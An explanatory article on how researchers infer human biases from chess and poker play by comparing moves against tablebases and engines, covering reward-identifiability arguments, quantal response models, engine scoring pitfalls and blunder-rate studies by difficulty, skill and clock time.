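# Inferring human biases from game play with reference optimal policies

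## Why games with known goals reveal human error

Researchers can infer biases in human judgement by comparing the choices people make in a game with those of a perfect or very strong player. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists use this method, most often with chess and poker, because both have large archives of recorded play and computer players stronger than any human. The comparison works because the researcher knows, or nearly knows, what the players are trying to do. In most of life, the researcher does not know people's goals, so a strange choice may come from a strange goal as easily as from a mistake.

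### Goal or error

A choice depends on what a person wants, what they believe about their situation, and how they get from there to an action, but an observer sees only the action. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects the work to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Nearly everyone would call this the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. But the student's actions also fit someone who overestimated the time needed and wanted to finish even later, or someone who enjoys long nights of writing. These explanations are silly because of what we already believe about students, but nothing in the student's behaviour rules them out.

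Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) stated this difficulty as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, represents what the person wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour, and includes the person's good sense, shortcuts and blind spots. Together they produce a policy, π = p(R), which gives the probability of each action in each situation the person can face. The observer already knows π completely, so a shortage of data cannot be the obstacle. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether the observer can work back from π to R and p.

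An agent's policy π does not determine its reward function, because three different kinds of agent can all follow π. The first is rational and has reward R, so in each situation it takes the action that R ranks highest. The second is anti-rational and has reward −R, so it takes the action that −R ranks lowest, which is the same action. The third follows π whatever its reward function is, so any reward function fits it, including one that is zero everywhere. In chess, the same winning moves could come from a player who wants to win and plays well, one who wants to lose but is very bad at losing, or one who moves the pieces by habit and wants nothing.

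Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not identify a person's true planner and reward function. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Any pair that fits the behaviour must be able to generate π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. The habit-follower needs hardly anything beyond π, and neither does a rational agent whose reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. Reversing the signs of planner and reward together adds only a few characters. A believable account of a human being is much longer, since it has to specify how strong each bias is and where it appears.

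Parts of this argument are weaker than the rest. Program length depends on the programming language, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann also offer only qualitative arguments for their conjecture that the believable account is the more complex one. The sign reversal does not depend on that conjecture, and it is the most serious problem for anyone studying error, because the two readings predict the same next move but imply opposite conclusions about whether it was a mistake. Further observation cannot show which reading is right. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates this with two scientific theories that make identical predictions, so no evidence ever changes their relative probability.

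Economists call the same obstacle the identification problem, and they usually count beliefs among the unknowns. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) illustrates the size of the problem with a model that has ten situations and three possible actions in each. A complete record of behaviour provides 20 independent numbers, but there are 321 unknowns, made up of the person's rewards, their beliefs about what each action leads to, and the weight they give to the future. Inferring them all therefore requires something beyond the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions because they express a view about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable conduct.

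### What a closed game fixes

Sometimes the extra assumption is so mild that hardly anyone would dispute it. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Köszegi and Rabin (2008) imagine a person who has watched a fair coin and may now bet on the next flip. A correct bet on heads wins a dollar with probability 0.55, and a correct bet on tails wins it with probability 0.45. Because the coin is fair, heads is the better bet. Suppose the person bets on tails after seeing six heads in a row. If they like money and do not care about coins for their own sake, they must think tails has at least a 55% chance, which is wrong. Their choice could still be rational if they liked betting on tails after a run of heads. Köszegi and Rabin call such preferences "wacky", which is a fair judgement about people, but the bets alone do not prove it.

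A closed game serves the same purpose on a larger scale. It has fixed rules, a known set of legal actions and a stated payoff. Rawat and Rust use chess as their example of a known reward: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Salant and Spenkuch (2024) point out in *Complexity and Satisficing* that outside such settings, researchers often cannot list the options a person had and rarely observe the person's beliefs or the details of the payoffs. In chess, the options are the legal moves, and the player and the researcher both know the rules.

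The stated payoff matters only if players care about it. In tournaments, prize money helps give them a reason to. In the online games that Salant and Spenkuch study, the incentive is the player's rating, a public number that rises with wins and falls with losses. They describe their evidence that players care intensely about ratings as anecdotal, but the claim is plausible, and the method requires only that most players would rather win than lose.

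Once the payoff fixes R, it rules out the anti-rational player with reward −R, so a move that throws away a win counts as an error. It does not rule out the habit-follower, because playing by rote is consistent with any reward function, including the real one. An observer can still measure error, since a bad move lowers the player's expected payoff by the same amount whatever produced it. But knowing R and π shows only what the planner does with this one goal. It does not yet show what the same person would do with another goal, or whether a bigger prize would make them more careful.

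Knowing the rules matters as much as knowing the goal. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove this for a person who chooses repeatedly among options with unknown chances of success, such as slot machines. Suppose one gambler fails to register a fifth of all wins, so a machine that pays out half the time seems to pay out 40% of the time. This gambler's choices follow exactly the same probabilities as those of a gambler who registers every win but whose machines pay out a fifth less often, provided the two start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule. Someone who sees only the choices, and does not know the true odds, can only guess which gambler is which. This ambiguity does not arise in chess, because the rules determine how each move changes the position.

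Martin and Sandholm's *Bayesian Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Policy Recommendation* studies the reverse problem, in which an observer watches two people play a game whose payoffs the players know but the observer does not. Watching people play a game rather than go about everyday life therefore reveals their errors only if the observer also knows the payoffs.

All of this assumes that the player is trying to win, which is occasionally false. In September 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, met Hans Niemann in an online tournament two weeks after losing to him in St. Louis. *Magnus Carlsen resigns from rematch with Hans Niemann after opening move* (The Irish Times, 2022) reported that Carlsen made one move with the black pieces, resigned and disconnected. He accepted a full loss in a position that any strong program would score as close to level. Treating the resignation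 as an error would imply that the best player in the world could not judge an opening. The Spectator's *The Generation game* (2022) called it "clearly in protest", against a background of cheating allegations. The moves alone could not have revealed that motive. Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from poker, in which a woman may prefer to lose money to an opponent she hopes to charm.

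Cases this blatant are easy to remove from a data set, but subtler ones do more harm. A player who needs only a draw to secure first prize has no reason to prefer a win, and loses nothing they care about by giving up winning chances for safety. Here the payoff of the game differs from the payoff of the tournament.

### Measuring a departure

Once the goal is known, an observer can judge human choices against a reference policy, which is the policy of a perfect or very strong player. In chess, the cleanest measure is the minimax value of a position, which is the result (a win, a draw or a loss) when both sides play perfectly from there. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) defines a blunder as a move that worsens this value for the player who makes it, for example by turning a win into a draw. Choosing a slow win over a quick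 one is not a blunder, and a player in a lost position cannot blunder because the value is already at its lowest. Computers have worked out exact values only for positions with few pieces, and these values are stored in tablebases. For other positions, researchers rely on estimates from chess engines.

A departure from the reference policy is not yet a bias. A bias is a departure in a predictable direction that the player's goal does not justify. Random error means departures with no predictable direction once the values of the options are known. The last condition matters, because random error in this sense still has some shape: people make small mistakes more often than large ones. The usual way to express that shape is quantal response, a model in which better actions are chosen more often, but not always:

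P(a) ∝ exp(λQ(a))

Here Q(a) is the value of action a, and λ sets how closely choice follows value. The probability of choosing an action is exp(λQ(a)) divided by the sum of exp(λQ) over all available actions. At λ = 0 the player picks at random, and as λ grows, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1.

Suppose a player can choose among three moves, worth 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 points on average, where a win is 1 point and a draw is half a point.

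| Move | Value | Probability at λ = 2 | Probability at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 44% | 72% |
| B | 0.5 | 36% | 27% |
| C | 0.2 | 20% | 1% |

The first player loses about 0.12 points per decision compared with always choosing A, and the second loses about 0.03. The players differ only in precision. Neither has a bias, since both miss the best move just as the values predict.

Now suppose that B is a capture, the other two moves are not, and a third player, over many positions like this one, chooses A 50% of the time, B 45% and C 5%. In the model, the ratio of any two probabilities depends only on λ and the difference in value. Choosing A only slightly more often than B implies a λ of about 1, but choosing B nine times as often as C implies a λ of about 7. No single λ fits both, so value alone does not explain the choices, and a liking for captures becomes a serious candidate explanation.

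The formula depends only on the product of λ and Q. If a researcher scores the same game from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, every difference in value doubles, and λ has to halve to describe the same player. Estimates of λ from studies with different scales therefore cannot be compared without rescaling. A player with λ = 10 who wants to win also has the same choice probabilities as one with λ = −10 who wants to lose. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's sign reversal, and only outside knowledge of the goal removes the ambiguity.

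A good fit to the formula does not establish that players make errors. Rawat and Rust derive the same formula (with σ in place of 1/λ) by assuming that people make no mistakes. Each person takes the option that is best for them, and the choices look random only because the observer cannot see some of what they care about. In a serious chess game, misjudged positions are a more likely source of variation than hidden tastes, but that conclusion relies on knowledge of chess.

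### Open and hidden information

In chess, both players see the whole board, so a researcher with a copy of the position has the same facts about the game that the player had. If a player misjudges the position, hidden information is not the cause. The reference policy can also be simple, because every position has at least one move that preserves the minimax value, and a perfect player can always choose such a move without randomizing.

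Poker lacks both conveniences. Each player holds cards the other cannot see, so each must act on an information set, which is all the situations that player cannot tell apart. Suppose a player must pay $100 to stay in a hand, with no more betting to come, and will collect the $300 already on the table if their cards are better. Calling breaks even when they have a 25% chance of winning. A player who estimates the chance at 30% is right to call, while one who estimates it at 20% is right to fold, even if the opponent's hand turns out to be weaker and folding forfeits the $300. To judge the fold, a researcher needs to know what the player had reason to believe, but the record contains only the cards and the bets.

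The best play may also be random. Opponents soon stop calling a player who bets only with strong hands, so good players sometimes bluff, and do so unpredictably. A strategy (the usual word for a policy in poker) that chooses at random between actions with set probabilities is a mixed strategy. Suppose the reference strategy bets a certain hand 30% of the time and checks it, passing without a bet, the other 70%. A single bet or check is consistent with that strategy. Only a long run of similar hands could show that a player bets too often, and similar hands are hard to collect when the opponents and the earlier betting keep changing. Serving in professional tennis is somewhat similar. Rawat and Rust report that researchers can recover servers' beliefs about where to aim, because it is reasonable to assume that a server wants only to win the game, but the researchers still had to restrict the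 form those beliefs could take.

### From a move to a bias

Inferring a bias from play takes five steps. The order matters because an error in an early step affects all the later ones. The hypothesis that amateur chess players capture too readily can serve as an example.

1. Choose a reference. It has to be much stronger than the players under study, and it has to pursue the payoff they pursue. A reference that itself overrates captures would hide the bias.

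2. Measure the loss, meaning the value of the best available move minus the value of the move played. Counting disagreements with the reference is not enough, because several moves may be equally good, and a player who picks a different one of them has lost nothing.

3. Adjust for circumstances. Anderson and colleagues sort these into the skill of the player, the time available and the difficulty of the decision. If captures come up mostly when players are short of time, captures will look worse than other moves even though the clock is to blame.

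4. Test for a pattern. Players who choose at random will sometimes make a bad capture, so the existence of bad captures proves nothing. The hypothesis predicts that players capture more often than the value of the capture warrants, and that they keep doing so in games the researcher did not use to form the idea.

5. Rule out good reasons. Minimax value assumes a perfect opponent, and real opponents are not perfect. Of two moves that both lead to a draw, one may set the opponent much harder problems, and Anderson and colleagues note that the choice between them can matter even though neither is a blunder by their definition. A capture can also clear the board and make the rest of the game easier to play. For someone with thirty seconds left, that may be worth a small loss in value.

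## Choosing a reference player for chess

Tablebases are exact, but most decisions in a chess game come when the board has too many pieces for them to cover. A study of whole games therefore has to rely on an engine's estimates at least until the endgame.

### Tablebases

A program that builds a tablebase works backwards from the end of the game. It takes every legal arrangement of a given set of pieces and marks each checkmate as a loss for the player to move. Then it applies two rules over and over:

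- If a player has at least one move to a position that is lost for the opponent, the position is a win.
- If every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, the position is a loss.

Each pass solves positions one move further from checkmate. When a pass solves no new positions, all the remaining ones are draws, because neither player can force a win. The results are exact because the program checks every legal move rather than estimating how good a position is.

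Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the smaller tables have to be built first. Promotions are harder to handle because they change which pieces are on the board but not how many. Lichess' *Op1*, the free chess site's announcement of new tables, gives the example of king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn, which requires solving 175 other eight-piece endings. Only eight would be necessary if pawns always became queens, but the table would then be wrong for the occasional positions where the only good promotion is to a lesser piece.

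Complete tables now exist for positions with up to seven pieces, kings included. About 420 trillion legal positions have exactly seven pieces. Marc Bourzutschky, working with Lichess, has added the eight-piece positions in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file, except some with very one-sided material. These make up only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that players reach, because a game starts with eight such pairs of pawns and at least one pair often survives. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, Ronald de Man, who wrote the widely used Syzygy tables and posts as syzygy, estimated in 2026 that a full eight-piece set would fill 1.5 to 2 petabytes. He does not expect it before the end of 2030.

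A tablebase is exact only for the rules it includes. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so some forced wins take too long and can end in a draw. According to python-chess' *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing*, the Syzygy tables account for this rule but leave out positions in which a player may still castle. Bourzutschky's tables measure the distance to the next winning capture, promotion or mate, and some of their wins may be draws in a tournament. Programming mistakes can also make a table wrong, so it is valuable to build tables independently. When syzygy built the table for four knights against two rooks with new software, the totals of wins, draws and losses matched Bourzutschky's.

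Positions with few pieces are still hard enough to be worth studying. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, Black had exactly one drawing move at move 66. Analysts took about thirty years to establish this convincingly, and Lichess users can now look it up. However, endgames are a selected sample. Games that a player loses early never reach one, and the new eight-piece tables cover only positions with at least one pair of facing pawns. A habit found in endgames may be weaker or stronger in the middle of the game.

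### Engines

An engine works forwards from a position, trying each legal move and then each reply, and scores the position at the end of every line. It then works back up the lines, assuming that each player chooses the move with the best score for their own side. When it finishes, it repeats the search one ply (a move by one player) deeper.

A full search of this kind soon becomes impossible. White has 20 legal moves at the start and usually more later. The Stockfish project, which makes the strongest engine, estimates that examining every move would limit a search to a depth of 8 or perhaps 10 plies. Stockfish therefore discards most moves that look poor, examines others only briefly, and follows forcing moves, such as checks, further. At depth 50, version 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per ply on average. A depth-50 search is therefore very selective and can miss a short checkmate that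 a complete search would find.

The score can be wrong because the engine discarded a move that mattered or because it misjudged the position at the end of a line. In current versions, a neural network trained on hundreds of billions of positions evaluates those final positions. Its evaluations are very good, but they are not proofs.

Engines are still far stronger than people. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%, counting a draw as half a point. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who advises the World Chess Federation on cheating cases, put the best engines above 3600 in course notes from early 2025, the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024). Only four people were then rated 2800 or more. With a gap of 800 points, the Elo formula predicts that the human would score about one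 point in a hundred games. Stockfish 18 was stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware, and Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gained up to another 44 points. These ratings come mostly from games between engines, so the exact gap between engines and humans is an extrapolation. Measuring it properly would require a human to get at least a few draws and wins against an engine.

A chess engine reaches its full strength only at full power, and researchers who analyse thousands of games often run it at much less. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) used Rybka 3, a leading engine of its day, at a search depth where they estimated its rating at between 2650 and 2700. Some of the players they studied were rated 2700, so the reference was no stronger than those players, although it was consistent and examined every reasonable move.

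### Turning a score into a loss

Engines usually give scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, with a positive score meaning that the player to move is ahead. If the best move is worth +48 and the player chooses one worth −27, the loss is 75 centipawns. A player's average centipawn loss is the mean of these losses over many moves.

A loss of 40 centipawns in an older study may not equal a loss of 40 in a newer one. Engine scores once corresponded roughly to material, but Stockfish now sets its scale so that +100 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong engine.

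Expected score is easier to interpret. It is the average number of points a player gets from a position, or the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. In Regan's *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), a plot of players' average results against the engine's score follows an almost perfect logistic curve:

E(c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−kc))

Here c is the score in centipawns and k sets the steepness, which depends on the engine's scale. Lichess uses k = 0.00368208, based on games between players rated around 2300. With that value, losing 300 centipawns reduces a player's winning chances much more in a level position than in a won one.

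| Position | Score before | Score after | Expected score before | Expected score after | Loss in expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0 | −300 | 0.500 | 0.249 | 0.251 |
| Won | +1200 | +900 | 0.988 | 0.965 | 0.023 |

In the level position, the move lowers the player's expected score by a quarter of a point. In the won position, it lowers it by about a fortieth of a point, because a player who is nine pawns ahead almost always wins. An average of centipawn losses would count the two moves as equally bad, so a player who often wins easily could look careless because of mistakes that hardly affect results.

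The curve that converts evaluations to expected scores has to suit the players being studied. At +100 centipawns, the Lichess formula gives an expected score of 0.59. When Stockfish plays itself, the side with that evaluation wins half the time, so its expected score is about 0.75 if nearly all the other games are draws. The difference arises because engines win from small advantages more often than people do. A researcher studying grandmasters should therefore fit the curve to grandmasters' games, as *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation* did. It started with about 4,500 recent games and kept those in which one player was rated above 2500 and the other was within 50 points.

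Expected score also combines outcomes that a player may care about separately. A certain draw and an even gamble between winning and losing both have an expected score of 0.5. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that the engine's networks have predicted separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss since July 2019. When a draw would be enough for first prize, the researcher can use these probabilities to value a draw as the player did.

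### Larger errors in lopsided positions

Converting to expected score does not remove every effect of the position. Regan and Haworth used Rybka to measure average loss in more than 150,000 games and grouped the moves by how far ahead or behind the player was. Average loss grew steadily from zero advantage upwards, not just above a one-pawn advantage, where they had thought players might become less careful. Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, report that it almost doubled between near-equality and an advantage of just over half a pawn. It was higher still for players behind by the same amount. The pattern persisted with better engines and more data. In Regan's *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016), which draws on 2.9 million positions, players rated 2600 lost an average of 0.06 pawns per move in level positions and 0.12 when they were 0.75 pawns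 ahead.

This change is too large to be explained by sensible players relaxing when little is at stake. On the Lichess curve, a small slip at half a pawn ahead loses about 99% as many points as the same slip in a level position. The curve would have to be more than eight times as steep to halve the loss. Regan and his colleagues suggest that people perceive differences in value in proportion to the overall advantage, much as a shopper notices a dollar's difference in the price of a coffee but overlooks it in the price of a sofa. Another possible explanation is that unbalanced positions are more tactical, and engines outclass people most at tactics. When a reader proposed this, Regan accepted that it could be part of the answer but thought it did not account for a trend that stays linear all the way down to zero.

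To compare players across different positions, Regan rescales the loss. He gives each hundredth of a pawn full weight at equality and less weight as the advantage grows for either side:

scaled loss = ∫ dz / (1 + |z|), from the value of the move played to the value of the best move

The values v are in pawns. When the two moves' values have the same sign, the result is the difference between their ln(1 + |v|). For a half-pawn error, this rescaling gives quite different results from expected score.

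| Value of best move | Value of move played | Loss in expected score | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.046 | 0.41 |
| +2 | +1.5 | 0.042 | 0.18 |
| −2 | −2.5 | 0.039 | 0.15 |

A half-pawn mistake loses a player nearly as many points when they are two pawns ahead as when the position is level, but Regan's scale gives the mistake less than half as much weight when the player is ahead. The scale also gives slightly less weight to mistakes by a player who is behind than by one who is ahead, which offsets the larger raw losses of players in worse positions.

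Regan and Haworth chose this formula because it made the average loss roughly equal at every level of advantage. This suits their purpose of estimating skill from moves without penalising players for the kind of position they get. But the formula is unsuitable for studying whether people become careless when ahead, because it removes the pattern such a study would need to detect. Expected score is the better measure for that question because it shows how much the slips reduce the result a player can expect.

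A good statistical fit does not settle which measure to use. Regan plotted average raw loss against Elo rating and got a nearly perfect straight line, implying a rating of about 3200 for a player who never erred. Rescaling the losses improved the fit and raised the implied rating of perfect play to about 3400. Engines had already passed 3200 on the rating lists, but without that fact the first line would have looked convincing.

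### Faults in the engine's verdict

The most obvious danger is searching too shallowly. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, describe an endgame in which Leela Chess Zero had two winning king moves but chose a third that only drew. It kept choosing the wrong move until its search reached about 12,000 simulations, the unit of search effort in Leela. Errors from shallow search matter most when they resemble the suspected bias. If the drawbacks of a capture tend to appear later in the search than those of a quiet move, a shallow engine will overrate captures and hide the amateurs' tendency to capture too often.

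Asking the engine to score several moves at once makes the problem worse. Stockfish's developers recommend analysing a single line, because time spent on other moves weakens the choice of the best one. But calculating a loss requires a value for the move played, which is often not the engine's choice. One solution is to run a separate search from the position after that move. The two searches will not agree perfectly, and the move played sometimes scores higher than the supposed best move. Researchers often set these negative losses to zero, but they should first check how large the losses are, to get a rough idea of the noise in the measurement.

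An engine's verdicts on moves also change as it searches deeper. In Regan's *A Chess Firewall at Zero?* (2016), comparing scores at depths 5, 10, 15 and 20 separates immediate disasters, such as leaving a queen where the opponent can take it, from mistakes that only a long search exposes. These changes become a problem when a study reports only one depth and another would have given a different result.

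*Statistical Pitfalls and Lessons from a Model of Human Decision-Making at Chess* (Regan, 2016) reports that two or more moves tie for best in 8–10% of positions, and many more are nearly tied. Leading engines agree on the best move in only 70-odd percent of positions from human games. If every disagreement counted as an error, one top engine would seem to err on roughly a quarter of its moves when judged by another. Measuring how much value a move loses, instead of whether it matches the engine's choice, avoids most of this problem. Even among tied moves, though, Regan and Haworth found that people play the first-listed one more often than the others. An engine uses the results of each round of search to order moves for the next, so the first-listed move may be one that already looked good at a shallow depth, where a human would notice it too.

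A reference player's faults are hardest to recognise when they look like human psychology. Regan examined 90,045 positions from games between players rated 2600 or higher and counted moves that lost at least 1.5 pawns. In nearly level positions, these errors were about six times as common when the engine rated the player slightly behind as when it rated the player slightly ahead. Regan doubts that this happens because being behind rattles people, since the error rate changes abruptly at a score of exactly 0.00 and the change is sharpest among the best players.

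Regan suspects that the jump comes from the way engines score repetition. Many complicated positions lead to a repeating sequence of moves that neither side can safely leave, and the engine scores them all 0.00. A player who errs from a slightly better position has a good chance of landing in one of these and losing almost nothing by the engine's score, while a player who errs from 0.00 or below lacks this protection. Regan predicts that the jump will be absent from games that forbid repetition or rarely end in draws. Such games could test the explanation, which his chess data alone do not confirm.

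Tablebases avoid these faults, but their win/draw/loss values don't measure how hard a move makes the game for the opponent. Anderson and colleagues suggest a "softer" definition of a blunder that would also count choosing one drawing move when another has often led opponents to err in past games. They do not use this definition in their study because it depends on how people play as well as on the position. Engine scores have much the same limitation as tablebases. Lichess warns users that Stockfish can assess whether a move is sound but not how difficult it was to find.

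### Checking the reference

An engine's accuracy can be tested directly wherever a tablebase gives the answer. Haque and colleagues ran Leela on every three- and four-piece position in which a player could make a mistake. The network alone, with no search, chose moves that worsened the minimax value in about 48,000 of 20.6 million four-piece positions. With 400 simulations per move, Leela made 714 mistakes in the four-piece positions and none in the three-piece positions. In drawn positions with a queen against a rook, the network alone failed 2% of the time, far more often than in won positions with the same pieces.

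A researcher can run a similar test on the games under study by analysing the positions with seven pieces or fewer at the same engine settings as the rest. The engine must not have access to the tablebase during the test, or the test will compare the tablebase with itself. The direction of the engine's errors matters more than their number, because a few dozen that all overrate captures could create the bias the researcher hopes to find, while a few hundred with no pattern will add noise. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, since an engine can evaluate four-piece positions perfectly and still misjudge positions with many pieces.

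For crowded positions, the best available check is to repeat the analysis with a second engine. Regan found a fault in Stockfish 7 this way, when its figures at depth 5 looked wrong beside those of Komodo, another leading engine. Changing one line of Stockfish's code removed much of the discrepancy. But agreement between engines is weaker evidence than disagreement, because engines may share mistakes. Both Stockfish and Komodo showed the jump in errors at 0.00, which may be an artefact of how engines in general treat draws. Even engines of different designs may share mistakes. Stockfish 19 was trained on positions that a Leela network had scored, so Leela is no longer a fully independent check on it.

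The study should also repeat the analysis at greater depth and with both centipawns and expected score. If amateurs' excess of bad captures halves when the search goes from depth 10 to depth 20, much of the original excess came from the engine. If the excess appears in centipawns but vanishes in expected score, the captures probably occurred in games already won or lost. Other researchers can repeat these checks only if the study states the engine version, the amount of search, the number of lines and the formula for converting scores. Haque and colleagues also ran their engine on a single thread, because splitting the work among several makes its choices vary between runs.

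## Adjusting for difficulty, skill and time

A chess player who blunders on 8% of moves may still be better than one who blunders on 3%. Blunders are more likely when only one legal move keeps the win than when nearly every move does, and some players face such difficult positions more often than others. A researcher can therefore infer little about a person from an error rate without allowing for the difficulty of the positions, the player's general skill and the time available.

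### Millions of endgame decisions

Anderson and colleagues compared these three influences using about 200 million amateur games from the Free Internet Chess Server and about 1 million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They kept only positions with at most six pieces, where a tablebase identifies every blunder. They dropped positions in which a blunder was impossible and counted each position only once per game. This left 24.6 million decisions from the online games and 880,000 from the tournaments.

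For each decision, the researchers knew the position and the player's rating. The online records also included clock times, and for questions about time the researchers used only games in which each player had three minutes for all their moves. The most common endgame positions occurred thousands of times, so they could compare many players' moves in the same position. Middlegame positions rarely recur often enough for that.

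### Blunder potential

Let n be the number of legal moves in a position and b the number that are blunders. Anderson and colleagues call the ratio β = b/n the blunder potential. It is the probability that a randomly chosen move is a blunder. It is always below 1, because at least one move preserves the minimax value.

People do better than random choice. Suppose a player is c times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder. Give each blunder a weight of 1 and each sound move a weight of c. The blunders then have a total weight of b and the sound moves c(n − b), so

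P(blunder) = b / (c(n − b) + b)

Dividing the top and bottom by n gives

P(blunder) = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

If c = 1, the player is choosing at random and the formula gives β. The best-fitting values of c were about 15 for the online players and about 100 for the tournament players. When half the legal moves are blunders, the formula predicts a blunder rate of 0.5 / (15 − 7) = 6.25% for online players and 0.5 / (100 − 49.5), or about 1%, for tournament players.

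| Blunder potential | Online players (c = 15) | Tournament players (c = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.25% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds, meaning the chance of a blunder divided by the chance of avoiding one:

odds of a blunder = (1/c) × β / (1 − β)

The factor β/(1 − β) depends only on the position, and c depends only on the player. A player with twice another's c has half the odds of blundering in every position. If the model were exactly right, a researcher could estimate c from any mixture of positions and compare players directly.

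The model is a simple form of quantal response in which moves have only two values, sound and unsound. It therefore treats turning a win into a draw the same as turning a win into a loss. It also assumes, unrealistically, that all blunders are equally tempting. If the only sound move is to recapture a queen, almost everyone will find it, even though β may be close to 1. Anderson and colleagues thought such obvious moves might make positions with a single sound move easier than their blunder potential implied, but on average players blundered more as the number of wrong alternatives grew. Counting blunders works well over many positions but can be badly wrong for a single one.

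Blunders differ partly in how hard they are to punish, which can be measured by looking one move further ahead. If most of the opponent's replies would give the advantage back, the blunder is hard to punish and probably also hard to recognise. In positions with only one sound move, players blundered more often when their mistakes were hard to punish. In positions with only one blunder, they blundered less often when it was hard to punish, and Anderson and colleagues left this reversal as an open question.

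### How much skill matters

Blunder rates fell smoothly as ratings rose, and by about the same proportion at every level of blunder potential. Differences between positions mattered more than differences between players. Among online players rated 1200 to 1800, the weakest blundered less often at a given blunder potential than the strongest did at a blunder potential 0.2 higher, although a 600-point rating lead gives the stronger player an expected score of about 97%. Tournament players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than online players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

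Skill can still decide games because a game contains many decisions. If one player blunders on 5% of difficult moves and another on 7.5%, a single move reveals little about which player made it. Over twenty such moves, the first player has a 36% chance of making no blunders and the second has a 21% chance.

Anderson and colleagues also tested how well each kind of information predicts a blunder. They trained decision trees on samples with equal numbers of blunders and sound moves, so guessing would be right half the time.

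| Positions compared | Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All common positions | Blunder potential alone | 73% |
| All common positions | All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| All common positions | Both players' ratings | 55% |
| All common positions | Time left | 53% |
| All common positions | Difficulty, ratings and time | 75% |
| Same n and b | Opponent's chances to err on the next move | 70% |
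| Same n and b | These chances, ratings and time | 71% |
| Exactly the same position | Player's rating | 62% |
| Exactly the same position | Time left | 54% |
| Exactly the same position | Rating and time | 63% |

Across all common positions, ratings and time did not improve predictions once the model included difficulty. Skill still mattered, but positions in this sample ranged from almost safe to almost impossible, and that variation outweighed the differences between players. When everyone faced the same position, the accuracy of predictions from rating alone rose from 55% to 62%. Researchers who want to learn about people, rather than forecast blunders, should give more weight to the comparison within a position.

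People who know chess are not especially good at predicting where others will blunder. Anderson and colleagues posted a quiz on two chess forums that showed pairs of endgame positions with the players' ratings and clock times. White had blundered in one position of each pair. The 720 participants picked that position 69% of the time and the model 79%, even though the participants could see the pieces and the model relied almost entirely on blunder potential.

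Blunders can also be predicted with more pieces on the board, but an engine then has to label them. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced the human-like chess model Maia, defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. A neural network given only the board predicted these blunders with 67.7% accuracy. Adding the players' ratings, their clocks and the engine's score raised this to 71.7%. Some of that gain may come from the engine's score rather than from skill and time.

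### Positions where stronger players err more

Averaging across positions hides cases where stronger players don't blunder less. Anderson and colleagues plotted blunder rate against rating separately for each of the most frequent endgame positions. In many positions, stronger players blundered less, but in several, rating made almost no difference, and in several others, stronger players blundered more often.

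A deliberate sacrifice cannot explain these cases. The player to move had a forced win and no sequence of moves could lead to anything worse than a draw, so giving up the win brought no later benefit. Another possible explanation was that stronger players were moving faster or had less time left. Anderson and colleagues repeated the analysis using only moves that took longer than the median of 0.735 seconds and began with at least ten seconds on the clock. The pattern remained, although a move made in 0.8 seconds still involves little thought.

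They suggest a parallel with children who first say "spoke", then "speaked" once they have learned the rule for past tenses, and later "spoke" again. A chess player may likewise learn a rule that is usually right and apply it where it fails. If so, the strongest players should do well in these positions again, but the online data contained too few such players to check this.

Nobody knows how common positions are in which stronger players do worse. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained a single model to predict human moves at every rating. The probability it gave the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of sampled positions, compared with 1% for the original Maia, which used a separate network for each rating group. These percentages measure the models' predictions rather than human play, and a tiny dip at one rating is enough to break a steady rise, so stronger people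 do not do worse in all of the other 73%. The confirmed cases are useful for research on bias because a general lack of skill cannot explain an error that becomes more common as skill increases.

### Time left on the clock

In the three-minute games, blunder rates varied little with the time remaining as long as players had at least about ten seconds left for the rest of the game, but they rose sharply below that. With ten seconds left, blunder rates ranged from about 5% to 7.5%, depending on rating. As the clock approached zero, they converged on about 11% at every rating, so skill made less difference. Difficulty again mattered more than time. Players rated in the 1500s blundered less with 8 to 12 seconds left than with over a minute left in positions whose blunder potential was 0.2 higher.

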